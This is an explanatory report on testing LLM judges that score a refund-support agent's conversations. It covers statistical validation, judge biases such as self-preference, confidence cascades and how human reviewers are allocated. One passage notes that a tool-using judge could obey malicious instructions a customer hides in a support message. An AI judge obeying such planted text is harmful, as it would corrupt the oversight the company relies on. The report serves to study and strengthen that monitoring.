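The 80% sensitivity is uncertain because it comes from only 40 failures. Its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the judge might miss between 70 and 245 failures a week. Specificity comes from 160 good traces and has a narrower interval, about 84% to 94%. The team would need roughly 250 failed traces to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points, and adding more good traces wouldn't help.

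The judge with the highest kappa isn't always the most useful. Suppose a judge with a stricter prompt flags 37 of the 40 failures but passes only 128 of the 160 good runs. Kappa falls to 0.57. This is probably the better judge for a criterion such as customer distress, where a miss can do lasting harm. For tone, its false alarms would waste reviewers' time. The team should write down the sensitivity and specificity it needs for each criterion before the final test, so that it isn't tempted to lower its requirements to match the results.

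### One question per call, and "unknown" as an answer

Anthropic advises, with good reason, giving each quality its own judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) attributes coarse scores to judges that have to assess many qualities in one pass. Separate questions also make errors easier to find. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 100 traces and reports agreement on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. An average would not show which question needs work. Without the share of positive labels, however, these agreement rates don't show how much better the judge did than one that always answers yes.

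Separate questions require more calls. Five questions on each of 10,000 conversations a week require 50,000 calls a week. Their false flags also add up, so the team should test the combined verdict as well as the separate ones.

The judge also needs a way to abstain when it can't decide, as Anthropic advises. The team should then report the judge's coverage (how many traces it decided) alongside its accuracy, as You and colleagues recommend in a later version of their survey. Otherwise, a judge can look accurate by avoiding hard cases.

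Suppose the support team's judge returns "Unknown" on 20 of the 200 traces, including six of the eight failures it had missed. It now flags 32 of the 34 failures it gives a verdict on, or 94%. This is an improvement only if somebody reads the other six. At the same rate on live traffic, the judge would leave 1,000 conversations undecided each week, more than three times as many as the reviewers can read.

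Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge reduces random variation, but a judge that lacks the payments record can make the same mistake every time. Its stated confidence can be wrong for the same reason.

### What studies of agents have found

*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences, found high agreement between its judge and human annotators. Across 100 traces, they agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. However, the two annotators each labelled a different half of the traces, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with each other. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.9% of criteria, which suggests that the scores depend little on the choice of model, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

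*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on simulated airline service and on everyday tasks such as messages and reminders. The paper split each task into subgoals written in plain language, such as cancelling a particular reservation. GPT-4.1 judged one subgoal at a time over several runs, and the majority verdict was used. When the agent was GPT-5, agreement between the judge and a person, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.92 for the everyday tasks.

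These figures come from 42 and 31 subgoals, each set drawn from ten conversations. Subgoals in the same conversation often succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 73 independent cases would. With other agent models, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94.

The researchers also let annotators mark a subgoal "ambiguous" and counted every such mark as agreement with the judge. They don't report how many there were, but a few can change the result considerably. Suppose a reviewer decides 36 of 40 subgoals and the judge agrees on 31 of those. With one plausible mix of successes and failures, kappa is about 0.64. Counting the four ambiguous subgoals as agreement raises it to about 0.70. If the reviewer had been forced to decide those four and had disagreed with the judge each time, kappa would have been about 0.45. It is better to report the number of ambiguous cases and calculate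 kappa without them.

Singh and colleagues studied conversations more like the support team's. Three annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 telecom and retail conversations with voice agents. Neither judge is a current model. The judges and annotators gave similar scores for turn efficiency, which compares the number of turns a task needed with the number it took.

In retail, the judges' average scores on ten measures broadly followed the first annotator's, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. Much of that agreement comes from one measure, the number of turns the agent took to recover from an error, which is on a larger scale than the rest. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published averages fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. In telecom, the correlations with that measure included were only 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5.

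The biggest gaps between the human and model scores were on safety. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as charges and cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. In telecom, the first annotator's average was 0.99, while GPT-4.1's was 0.20 and GPT-5's was 0.19. The other two annotators also gave high scores. The gap was smaller in retail, where the first annotator's average was 0.69, GPT-4.1's was 0.51 and GPT-5's was 0.43.

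Singh and colleagues write that the judges recorded far fewer safety events and that people were stricter. The scores fit the claim about safety events if a safety event means a proper confirmation. But the claim that people were stricter conflicts with the paper's own definitions, under which a higher score means a safer agent. By those definitions, the judges were much harsher than the people, and a team that believed people were stricter would adjust its judge in the wrong direction.

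They attribute the gap to a rubric that was unclear about handing a customer over to a person. When a SIM card is locked, a handover is the safe choice, but the judges sometimes marked it as a failure to finish the task. The support team can avoid this by stating in the criterion when a handover counts as a pass.

The human annotators also disagreed with each other. In one telecom setting, the three annotators put the average number of recovery turns at 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0, so no judge could match all three. Singh and colleagues also compared only averages, and a judge can get an average right while misjudging many individual conversations. If it misses ten failures and wrongly flags ten good runs, its failure rate will still match the reviewers'. The results show where judges and people differ, but they can't be used to calculate a judge's sensitivity or specificity.

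The phone-agent benchmark mentioned at the start allows more direct comparisons between judges. It contains 931 traces from six existing test sets and four agent models. A judge reviews screenshots, screen descriptions and the agent's actions. The researchers report that a judge's score on the benchmark predicts how useful the judge is for evaluating and training agents. Such benchmarks can help a team choose which judges to try, but checking whether an agent followed a refund policy is very different from checking its actions on a phone, so the team still needs its own labels.

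### Order, length and self-preference

Some errors are systematic. For example, a judge that compares two runs may favour one because of the order in which it sees them. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages and on agent traces, treats this order bias as a problem for traces as well as ordinary text. When Han and colleagues had judges compare an answer with a reference, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. A team comparing two versions of its agent can also run both orders, count a win only if the same version wins each time, and report how often the verdict changes. Another advantage of pass or fail criteria is that the judge can score one run at a time, which avoids order bias between runs.

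A judge has length bias if it favours a longer answer or trace even when the extra steps add nothing. *BabelJudge* tests for this by damaging a good trace in one of nine ways and asking the judge to pick the better version. The same method can expose a judge that overlooks a call to a nonexistent tool or a wrong value passed to a real one. The support team could add a few harmless, repeated order lookups to traces the judge marked as failing and see whether it now passes any of them.

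The test should also compare the judge's sensitivity on short and long conversations, not just the number of flags, because long conversations may actually fail more often. If the judge misses a larger share of failures in long conversations, the engineers can have it assess one part at a time. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where agents may take hundreds of steps on a computer, the judge has to decide for every step which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable and whether the step made progress.

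Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output that resembles its own. You et al. list it among the built-in biases of judges but don't say how large it is. *AgentLTL* guarded against it by using a judge model that was not among the agents tested. In Chong et al.'s study, agreement with people was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.60, compared with 0.80 or more for the other three agents. This is consistent with self-preference, but the samples were small and kappa doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh.

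The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different developer. If that isn't possible, the team can label runs from two agent models and compare the judge's sensitivity on each. This is especially important when the team is choosing which of the two models to release, since a judge that misses more of one model's failures will make that model look better.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

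Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't verify a change in the database unless the trace shows it. An agent-as-a-judge can look for the missing evidence before it decides. It might query the payments database, open a file, run code or search for the current version of a policy.

The measured gains from agentic judges are uneven. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that reason without tools, on benchmarks where the judge must pick the better of two answers. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that can run code, scored 83.7%. The three judges without tools scored between 70.4% and 73.9%, and the other four agentic judges scored lower still. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without tools scored 67.7%.

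This is weak evidence about agents. The judges were built on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, and choosing between two written answers seldom requires checking the state of a database. *trajectory-judge* cites some evidence in favour of tools, a 2025 study by Zhuge and colleagues in which a judge that inspected an agent's intermediate work outperformed an ordinary one.

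A team can measure the gain from a tool by running the same judge on the same labelled traces with and without it. Suppose five of the eight failures that the support team's judge missed were promised refunds that never reached the database. If a payments lookup caught all five, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 92.5%. But if every case needs the same lookup, code can do it and add the result to the judge's input, so giving the judge a tool is worthwhile mainly when the evidence it needs varies from case to case.

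You et al. warn that a judge with tools may also retrieve weak evidence, misread a result or follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it examines. A customer could write such instructions in a support message. The judge should therefore be able to read records but not change them. It should also see the records as they were when the run ended, because a refund that somebody issued by hand the next day would hide the agent's failure.

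### When to repeat the test

The result applies only to the judge and the kind of work tested. The team needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the judge model, the prompt or the evidence the judge receives. It can reuse traces it has already labelled, as long as it hasn't used them to refine the new version. The team should also specify the exact version of the judge model where the supplier allows this, so that an update doesn't change the verdicts unnoticed.

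If the rubric changes, reviewers must first relabel the affected traces. If the agent gets a new model, old traces aren't enough, because the new agent may fail in ways the judge hasn't been tested on. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% after such a change, while 7% of conversations still fail. The judge will flag 140 fewer conversations a week, and the agent will appear to have improved.

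The team also needs new labels when the agent starts handling new kinds of conversations. If the company starts selling subscriptions, a judge tested on kettle refunds may miss a cancellation that the agent handled badly. The team should label a set of subscription conversations and report the judge's results on them separately, because thousands of ordinary refunds would hide a poor result on subscriptions in a combined score.

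## Choosing which cases a person reads

Each week, the judge in the example flags 1,490 conversations and passes 8,510, and the reviewers can read 300. A conversation can be selected for review because a fixed rule requires it, the judge flagged it or had low confidence, two judges gave different verdicts, the customer complained, the trace looks unusual, or it was drawn at random. These methods find different failures, and nearly all of them miss some of the same ones.

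### Fixed rules for costly actions

Some actions should go to a person whatever the judge's verdict. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises companies to hand errors and high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, another account of the same guide, adds cases where the agent repeatedly fails at its task. A rule of this kind depends only on the action, so it still works when the judge is wrong. The invented company has such a rule for large refunds, and those reviews are in addition to the 300.

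The rule covers only actions that somebody thought to list. If nobody listed changes of delivery address, the agent can send a replacement laptop to a stranger without a person reviewing the change. The team also learns very little about small refunds from reviewing large ones, because the amounts, customers and policy may all differ.

### Flags and the audit sample

Failures are most concentrated in the flagged conversations. Of the 1,490 flagged conversations, 560 (38%) truly failed. If the reviewers read 300 of them, chosen at random, they should find about 113 failures, but they will find none of the 140 failures that the judge did not flag.

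Reviewers can't learn how many failures the judge misses by reading flags for more weeks. If the judge missed 1,400 failures a week instead of 140 and its flags stayed the same, it would catch 29% of failures instead of 80%, but the reviewers would still read 300 flags and confirm about 113 of them.

The audit sample separates the two cases, because it comes from the conversations that the judge passed. These are the failures the team should expect to find under four ways of spending the 300 reviews:

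| Reviews | Failures the judge flagged | Failures the judge missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from all conversations | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| 300 flagged | 113 | 0 | 113 |
| 240 flagged and 60 passed | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 300 passed | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the team moves 60 reviews from flagged to passed conversations, it misses about 22 failures that it would otherwise have found, but it gets a rough check on the judge. The 60 passed conversations contain about one missed failure on average, and in 37% of weeks they contain none. Finding none in a week is only weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because that result is compatible with as many as 400 missed failures. Over four weeks, the sample grows to 240 conversations with about four missed failures, and the chance of finding none drops to 2%.

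If the judge started to miss 1,400 failures, the audit would reveal the problem much sooner, because about ten of the 60 passed conversations would be failures. An audit of this size can therefore detect a large decline in the judge's accuracy within a week or two, but needs months to detect a small one. It is also nearly useless for finding rare failures. If the agent discloses one customer's data to another twice a week, and the judge passes both conversations, the audit will include one of them about once in 70 weeks.

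The team should draw the audit sample before setting cases aside for the other routes. If it first removes every passed conversation that led to a complaint, the remaining conversations will make the judge look more accurate than it is. A conversation selected by two routes needs only one review, which can count for both.

The audit should have a minimum size that doesn't depend on the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which a strong judge checks some of a cheap judge's cases. The checking rate starts at a fixed floor and rises as completed checks add evidence of a problem. The cheap judge's scores can't raise the rate, because that judge can't detect the change the checks are meant to find. The same applies when people do the checking. If a team audits less whenever the judge reports few failures, it will do the least auditing when the judge is missing them.

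### Complaints and unusual traces

A customer can know things that are missing from the trace, such as that the refund never arrived, so complaints are one of the few easy ways to find failures that the judge passed. But customers rarely complain about a mistake in their favour, can't complain about one they haven't noticed, and sometimes shop elsewhere instead of complaining. They also sometimes complain about a refusal that was correct.

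Suppose the reviewers move 30 of their 240 reviews from flagged conversations to complaints about conversations that the judge passed. If 40% of those complaints are justified, the reviewers will find 12 failures, compared with about 11 from 30 flagged conversations. The total hardly changes, but the judge missed all 12, so the engineers can use them to improve the judge.

Unusual traces are another source of cases to review. Husain and Shankar (2025) list several ways to look for them in an answer on sampling in *AI Evals*. Software can group traces with similar content and pick examples from each group, or pick traces with extreme values, such as a very long run time or many tool calls. The groups depend on which features the software compares, and an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. For example, a conversation may be long just because the customer had four questions.

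Between larger reviews, *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly outliers such as sessions with several retries. In TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), Clark says grouping traces can uncover problems that standard tests miss, such as "lazy" hallucinations about tool use. He runs Distributional, which works on this kind of analysis, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

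Selecting unusual conversations for review works well for finding new and strange failures. It does poorly on common ones, because a mistake the agent makes in every tenth conversation isn't unusual. A conversation that quotes last year's refund policy will also look normal if it is polite and of ordinary length.

### How a confidence threshold works

A judge can also report a confidence level with each label, and the team can send the low-confidence cases elsewhere. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted label without an explanation. In the paper's timing test, JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that received the doubtful cases, cost about $12.

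Most of the tests asked which of two answers was better. The procedure for such a pair has four steps:

1. JEV reads both answers and gives each a probability of being the better one, for example 0.93 for answer A and 0.07 for answer B.

2. It judges the same pair again with the answers in reverse order. If A now gets 0.85, its average is 0.89. The larger of the two averages is JEV's confidence.

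3. Software compares the confidence with a threshold. If the confidence reaches it, JEV's verdict is final. With a threshold of 0.9, 0.89 is too low.

4. GPT-6 Astra then judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its own verdict is final. No person takes part.

In a cascade, a cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger, more expensive model rescores those where the cheap judge has low confidence. This saves money without losing accuracy only if the cheap judge's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. On 4,850 public test items, this was mostly true of JEV, the cheap judge. On the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%. The expensive calls therefore went to items where they improved accuracy, although GPT-6 Astra still got a quarter of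 those items wrong.

### Setting the threshold on about 100 labels

To choose a threshold, the team needs about 100 labelled cases from its own work, with both judges' verdicts on each. It then replays the cascade at every threshold it is considering. Each case gets a score *d*, which is −1 if the cascade is wrong and the stronger judge alone is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. With *d̄* as the mean of these scores, *s* as their standard deviation and *n* as the number of cases, a threshold is acceptable if

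*d̄* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

The left side is a one-sided 95% lower bound on the change in accuracy. A threshold is acceptable if, even at this bound, the cascade is no more than two percentage points less accurate than the stronger judge. The team picks the acceptable threshold that escalates the fewest cases. If no threshold is acceptable, the team sends every case to the stronger judge.

Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the cascade loses two of 100 cases and gains none. The mean is −0.02 and *s* is about 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.014, or about −0.043. The threshold fails because the true loss could plausibly be 4.3 points, even though the mean alone looks just good enough. Li and colleagues got the same bound on one set of pairs and raised the threshold to 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing.

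Using the bound makes a loss of more than two points much less likely. In repeated simulations, a threshold chosen on the mean alone lost that much 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels the researchers used. With the bound and 96 labels, losses that large occurred about 5% of the time. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks, they occurred in 0.6% of the simulations.

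However, if the cascade and the stronger judge do equally well on every one of the 100 cases, *s* and the bound are both 0, as if the result were certain. The cascade's true loss rate could still be nearly 3%, which is a good reason to follow Li and colleagues' advice to check the chosen threshold on further labelled cases.

### What the cascade gained and where it failed

The study's best-known result is on 1,610 held-out pairs. The cascade escalated 31.5% of them and was right on 93.4% overall, 0.9 points more than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price. A cascade can beat its stronger judge because the cheaper judge is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. The researchers set the threshold at 0.9 using the mean alone on 96 labelled pairs, so the result doesn't test the lower-bound rule.

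The result also depends heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 1,610 pairs, 83% came from RewardBench, where the two judges are about equally accurate. On the 270 harder pairs from JudgeBench, the cascade escalated 65% and scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-6 Astra, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The test of the lower-bound rule used 570 pairs from two new sets, with 100 labelled pairs for each threshold. JEV got only 76.1% right on this material, so the rule set strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the cascade escalated 74% of the pairs. The cascade was 90.2% accurate, equal to GPT-6 Astra, and saved about a quarter of the cost. This result is the more reassuring one for a team deciding whether to trust the method, because the cascade became more expensive instead of less accurate.

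A judge's confidence is a poor guide when something misleads the judge. In one test, the wrong answer in each pair was more elaborately written than the right one. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on these pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was also the more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.99, the cascade would have matched GPT-6 Astra, but it would have had to escalate 76% of the pairs. A support agent's long, careful explanation of the wrong refund policy may mislead a judge in the same way.

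On 200 free-form prose responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated its correct judgments from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4, a more expensive judge, did little better, with 56.0% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96.

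### From a stronger model to a person

The support team can use the same procedure to pass doubtful cases from a cheap judge to a stronger one. It should use its own labels to set the thresholds, with separate ones for work as different as refunds and subscriptions, and test the result on new cases.

Replacing the stronger model with reviewers is difficult because too many cases would be escalated. Out of 10,000 conversations a week, escalating 31.5% would send reviewers 3,150 and escalating 74% would send them 7,400, but they can read only 300. In the study, the accuracy target determined how many cases the stronger judge received. With a fixed number of reviewers, the number of cases they can read determines the threshold instead. The team can still give reviewers the cases with the lowest confidence scores until their time runs out, but then it can't promise that the remaining verdicts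 meet any accuracy target.

The lower-bound rule also gets stricter when a person replaces the stronger judge. If the team treats the reviewer's verdict as correct, the cascade can at best match the reviewer's accuracy. One confident but wrong verdict from the judge in 100 labelled cases puts the bound at −0.026 and rules the threshold out.

Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already send low-confidence cases straight to experts. At high volume, a third layer may be more practical. The cheap judge would pass its low-confidence cases to a stronger judge, and people would read only those where the stronger judge also had low confidence. Li and colleagues didn't test a final human layer, and they tested JEV only on finished texts, not on long agent traces.

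One judge's confidence may also be much less reliable than another's. On RewardBench, 21% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini as the first judge, a threshold of 0.9 would have missed more than half of its errors.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measure a cascade against people instead of a stronger model. The team chooses the highest rate of disagreement with people that it will accept, called α. It also chooses δ, the chance it will accept that the procedure picks a bad threshold. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

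P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The team needs a calibration set of labelled cases used only to find the threshold. Software starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases accepted at that threshold. It uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is no higher than α, the software lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the one before it.

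The number of labels limits the level of agreement the team can guarantee. With δ at 10% and a judge that never disagrees with people on the accepted cases, the team needs 45 labeled accepted cases to guarantee 95% agreement and 230 to guarantee 99%.

Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence, because the judges they tested had confidence scores that were higher than their actual rate of agreement with people. They had the judge imitate five annotators, showing it five examples of each annotator's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. If the imitated annotators disagreed, confidence was low. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement with people.

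They then built a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now old models, and calibrated it on 500 comparisons of chatbot replies. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade reached a verdict on 63.2% of cases and left the rest undecided. It met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with a δ of 10%. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. Thresholds set without the upper bound met the target in fewer than 60% of the splits.

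The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random draw from the same population as the cases the judge will later evaluate. The researchers tested one departure from this assumption, calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others, and the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging for a team that changes its agent's model, but a company that starts selling subscriptions changes what its customers ask about, which is a bigger shift than the one tested.

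The guarantee also applies only on average across the accepted cases, so the judge may do much worse on a rare type of conversation. It doesn't cover the undecided cases, and at the coverage in the chatbot test, the support team would have about 3,700 of them a week.

Like plain agreement, the guarantee can be met by a judge that finds no failures. Because 93% of the 10,000 conversations are good, a judge that confidently passed all of them would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Jung and colleagues' judges chose between two replies, so always giving the same answer would not have worked there. The support team should apply the procedure only to passed conversations and set α from the number of misses it can tolerate. Even 98% agreement on 8,510 passed conversations would allow 170 missed failures a week, more than the judge misses now.

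### When judges make the same mistakes

A cascade can correct an error only if the second judge gets the case right. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors in 350 pairs. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of them but got the other 15 wrong too. The lower-bound rule ignores such shared errors because a case that both judges get wrong scores 0, so a threshold can pass the test even when both judges misread the same policy. Jung and colleagues' procedure counts these errors because it compares every verdict with human labels. If the judges are often wrong together, it sets stricter thresholds and leaves more cases undecided.

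Choosing cases for human review by judge disagreement has the same limit. If both judges pass a failed conversation, it never enters the review queue.

Suppose the support team adds a second judge that also catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good conversations. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the second would flag 112 of the 140 failures that the first missed, along with 837 good conversations that the first passed. About 12% of these disagreements would be failures, compared with 1.6% of the passed conversations in the audit sample. But if the second judge also missed 85% of those 140 failures, it would flag only 21 of them. With the same number of false flags, only 2.4% of the disagreements would be failures, so reviewing them would be hardly better than reviewing passed conversations at random.

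Studies of shared errors suggest that the worse case is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Choosing a judge from another developer is still a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it doesn't make the two judges' mistakes independent.

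In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV's 84 most confident errors on seven sets of human-rated texts with the verdicts of three inexpensive language models on the same cases. These models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 96% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since the human raters disagreed on most of the cases that several people rated. A cascade from JEV to one of these models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

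This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' work than it seems to. They wanted to keep a strong judge's accuracy at a lower price, and their cascade mostly did so. Rao and Callison-Burch also found large savings. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that adding a second judge will improve accuracy much.

A majority vote among models is less reliable when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

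The same data better support sending split votes to people. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer. That includes about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong, so a reviewer who saw every split vote could have corrected those errors. With 15 models, though, split votes may be too common for reviewers to read them all.

A team can check whether a second judge is worth paying for before running it on live traffic. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different prompts or models may add nothing once the team has the first judge's verdict. It suggests that a judge can still be worth calling on some cases, such as safety questions, even if not on all of them. The support team could run the second judge on labelled failures that the first one passed, but its test set contains only eight of these, so it should first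 add more from audits and complaints. If the second judge also misses most of them, the money is better spent on giving the first judge the evidence it lacks.

### Putting the queue in order

The reviewers have time for 240 flags out of 1,490, so somebody has to decide which ones. Starting with the likeliest failures seems natural, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a team should also consider what a review can achieve:

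review value = (chance of being wrong × ease of repair × impact) / cost of the review

They tested this on 720 constructed answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Ordering the answers by risk alone put about 142 wrong ones in the review queue, and ordering them by review value put in 144, the maximum. But software could use the available evidence to correct about 102 of the answers in the review-value queue, compared with 43 in the risk queue.

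Despite this gain, the review-value queue left out more harm than the risk queue did when the researchers weighted errors by severity. In the run they break down by error type, the review-value queue included none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because those were hard to repair. The researchers assigned the impact and ease-of-repair scores themselves and assumed that every review cost the same. The experiment shows that the order of the queue changes which errors get fixed, but it doesn't establish which weights a support team should use.

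For the refund agent, a promised refund that never reached the database should rank near the top of the review queue. A reviewer can confirm it in a minute, and the company can still pay the customer. A confusing explanation from last week is harder to fix. Conversations with customers in distress should skip the ranking and go to a person at once. The team should also read a random sample of flags, because it can't estimate a failure rate from flags it picked for being serious or easy to fix.

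Each case should include the reason it was sent to a reviewer. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that sends a case to a person either when repeated model calls don't settle on a label or when the model is confident that a specialist should see it. The system treats both kinds of case the same way, which the paper lists as a shortcoming because clinicians would learn more if they knew why they had received a case. The support team's engineers need the same information. If many conversations are sent for review because the judge's input lacked the payments record, the engineers can add it, and reviewers can spend that time on other cases.

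## Estimating quality from many machine scores and few human reviews

If the reviewers read 240 flagged conversations and 60 passed ones in a week, they find about 91 failures. Dividing 91 by 300 gives a failure rate of 30%, but the true rate is 7%. The reviewers judged every conversation correctly, but the estimate is too high because most of the sample was flagged, and flagged conversations are more likely to fail. The judge's flag rate of 14.9% is also too high, because most of its flags are false. The team can estimate the true rate by combining the reviewers' labels with the judge's flags.

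### Weighting each group by its share of traffic

Flagged conversations make up 14.9% of the week's traffic but 80% of the reviews. The team can undo this by calculating the failure rate in each group separately and weighting it by the group's share of traffic:

failure rate = share flagged × failure rate among flagged + share passed × failure rate among passed

The reviewers find 90 failures among the 240 flagged conversations (37.5%) and one among the 60 passed ones (1.7%). The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.149 × 37.5% + 0.851 × 1.7%, or 7.0%.

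Each flagged conversation that a reviewer reads represents about six conversations (1,490 / 240), and each passed one represents about 142 (8,510 / 60). Each failure found in the audit sample therefore adds 1.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 5.6% if reviewers find no failures there and 8.4% if they find two.

The usual formula for a 95% interval doesn't work when the audit sample contains no failures. It treats the failure rate among passed conversations as exactly zero and gives an interval of 4.7% to 6.5%, which excludes the true rate. But even if reviewers find no failures in 60 conversations, there could still be about 400 missed failures, which would put the overall rate at almost 10%. The team should use an interval designed for small counts, or combine reviews from several weeks.

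### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sampling. These are the standard errors for three ways to spend the 300 reviews, with each group weighted by its share of traffic:

| Reviews | Standard error | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from all conversations | 1.5 points | 21 |
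| 240 flagged and 60 passed | 1.5 points | 91 |
| 120 flagged and 180 passed | 1.0 points | 48 |

With the 240/60 split, reviewers find over four times as many failures as they would by reading at random, and they estimate the failure rate equally well. With the 120/180 split, they estimate the rate more precisely, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 9% instead of 4% to 10%, but find 43 fewer failures. They would need to read about 600 randomly chosen conversations to match that precision.

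No other split of the 300 reviews would measure the rate more precisely in this example. The best split gives each group reviews in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Verdicts on flagged conversations vary a lot (38% fail), while nearly all passed ones are good, but passed conversations are almost six times as common. The team won't know these failure rates in advance, but can estimate them well enough from earlier weeks.

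No split is best for both purposes, so the choice depends on how soon the team needs a precise figure. Over 13 weeks, the 240/60 split estimates the average failure rate with a standard error of about 0.4 points. A team that reports quality once a quarter can therefore keep looking mainly for failures. If it needs a good figure for a single week, it should move reviews to the passed conversations.

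### A known chance of review for every conversation

Weighting works only if the team knows each conversation's chance of review and that chance is never zero. Suppose 500 of the conversations that passed automated scoring are in Spanish and no reviewer reads Spanish. The estimate would be the same whether 5 or 250 of them should have failed. The team must either find someone to read a few of them or state that its figure excludes them.

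Reading the most suspicious flags first can inflate the estimate. If 60% of the top 240 flags are failures and the team treats them as typical of all 1,490, its estimate rises to 10.3%. To avoid this, the reviewers could read 180 flags in order of priority and draw the other 60 at random from the remaining 1,310. Each of the 180 then counts only for itself, and the 60 represent all 1,310.

Complaints work the same way. If the reviewers read all 30 complaints about passed conversations and confirm 12 failures, the weekly total rises by 12. Giving each failure the audit sample's weight of 142 would wrongly add about 1,700.

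Software should randomly select the conversations for review and store each one's chance of selection with its label, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that chance later. Reviewers also have to finish the whole sample. If they leave long conversations until last and run out of time, those conversations will have had a lower chance of review than the software recorded.

### Correcting the flag rate for the judge's errors

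A team with no labels from the current week can still correct the flag rate if it has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags some of the failures and, wrongly, some of the good conversations:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

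With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected rate is (0.149 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.049 / 0.70, or 7%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978.

The result is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. The team gets a failure rate of 4.3% if it assumes a specificity of 88%, and 9.6% if it assumes 92%. The judge's test narrowed the specificity only to between about 84% and 94%. At 94%, the formula gives 12%, and at 84% it gives a negative number.

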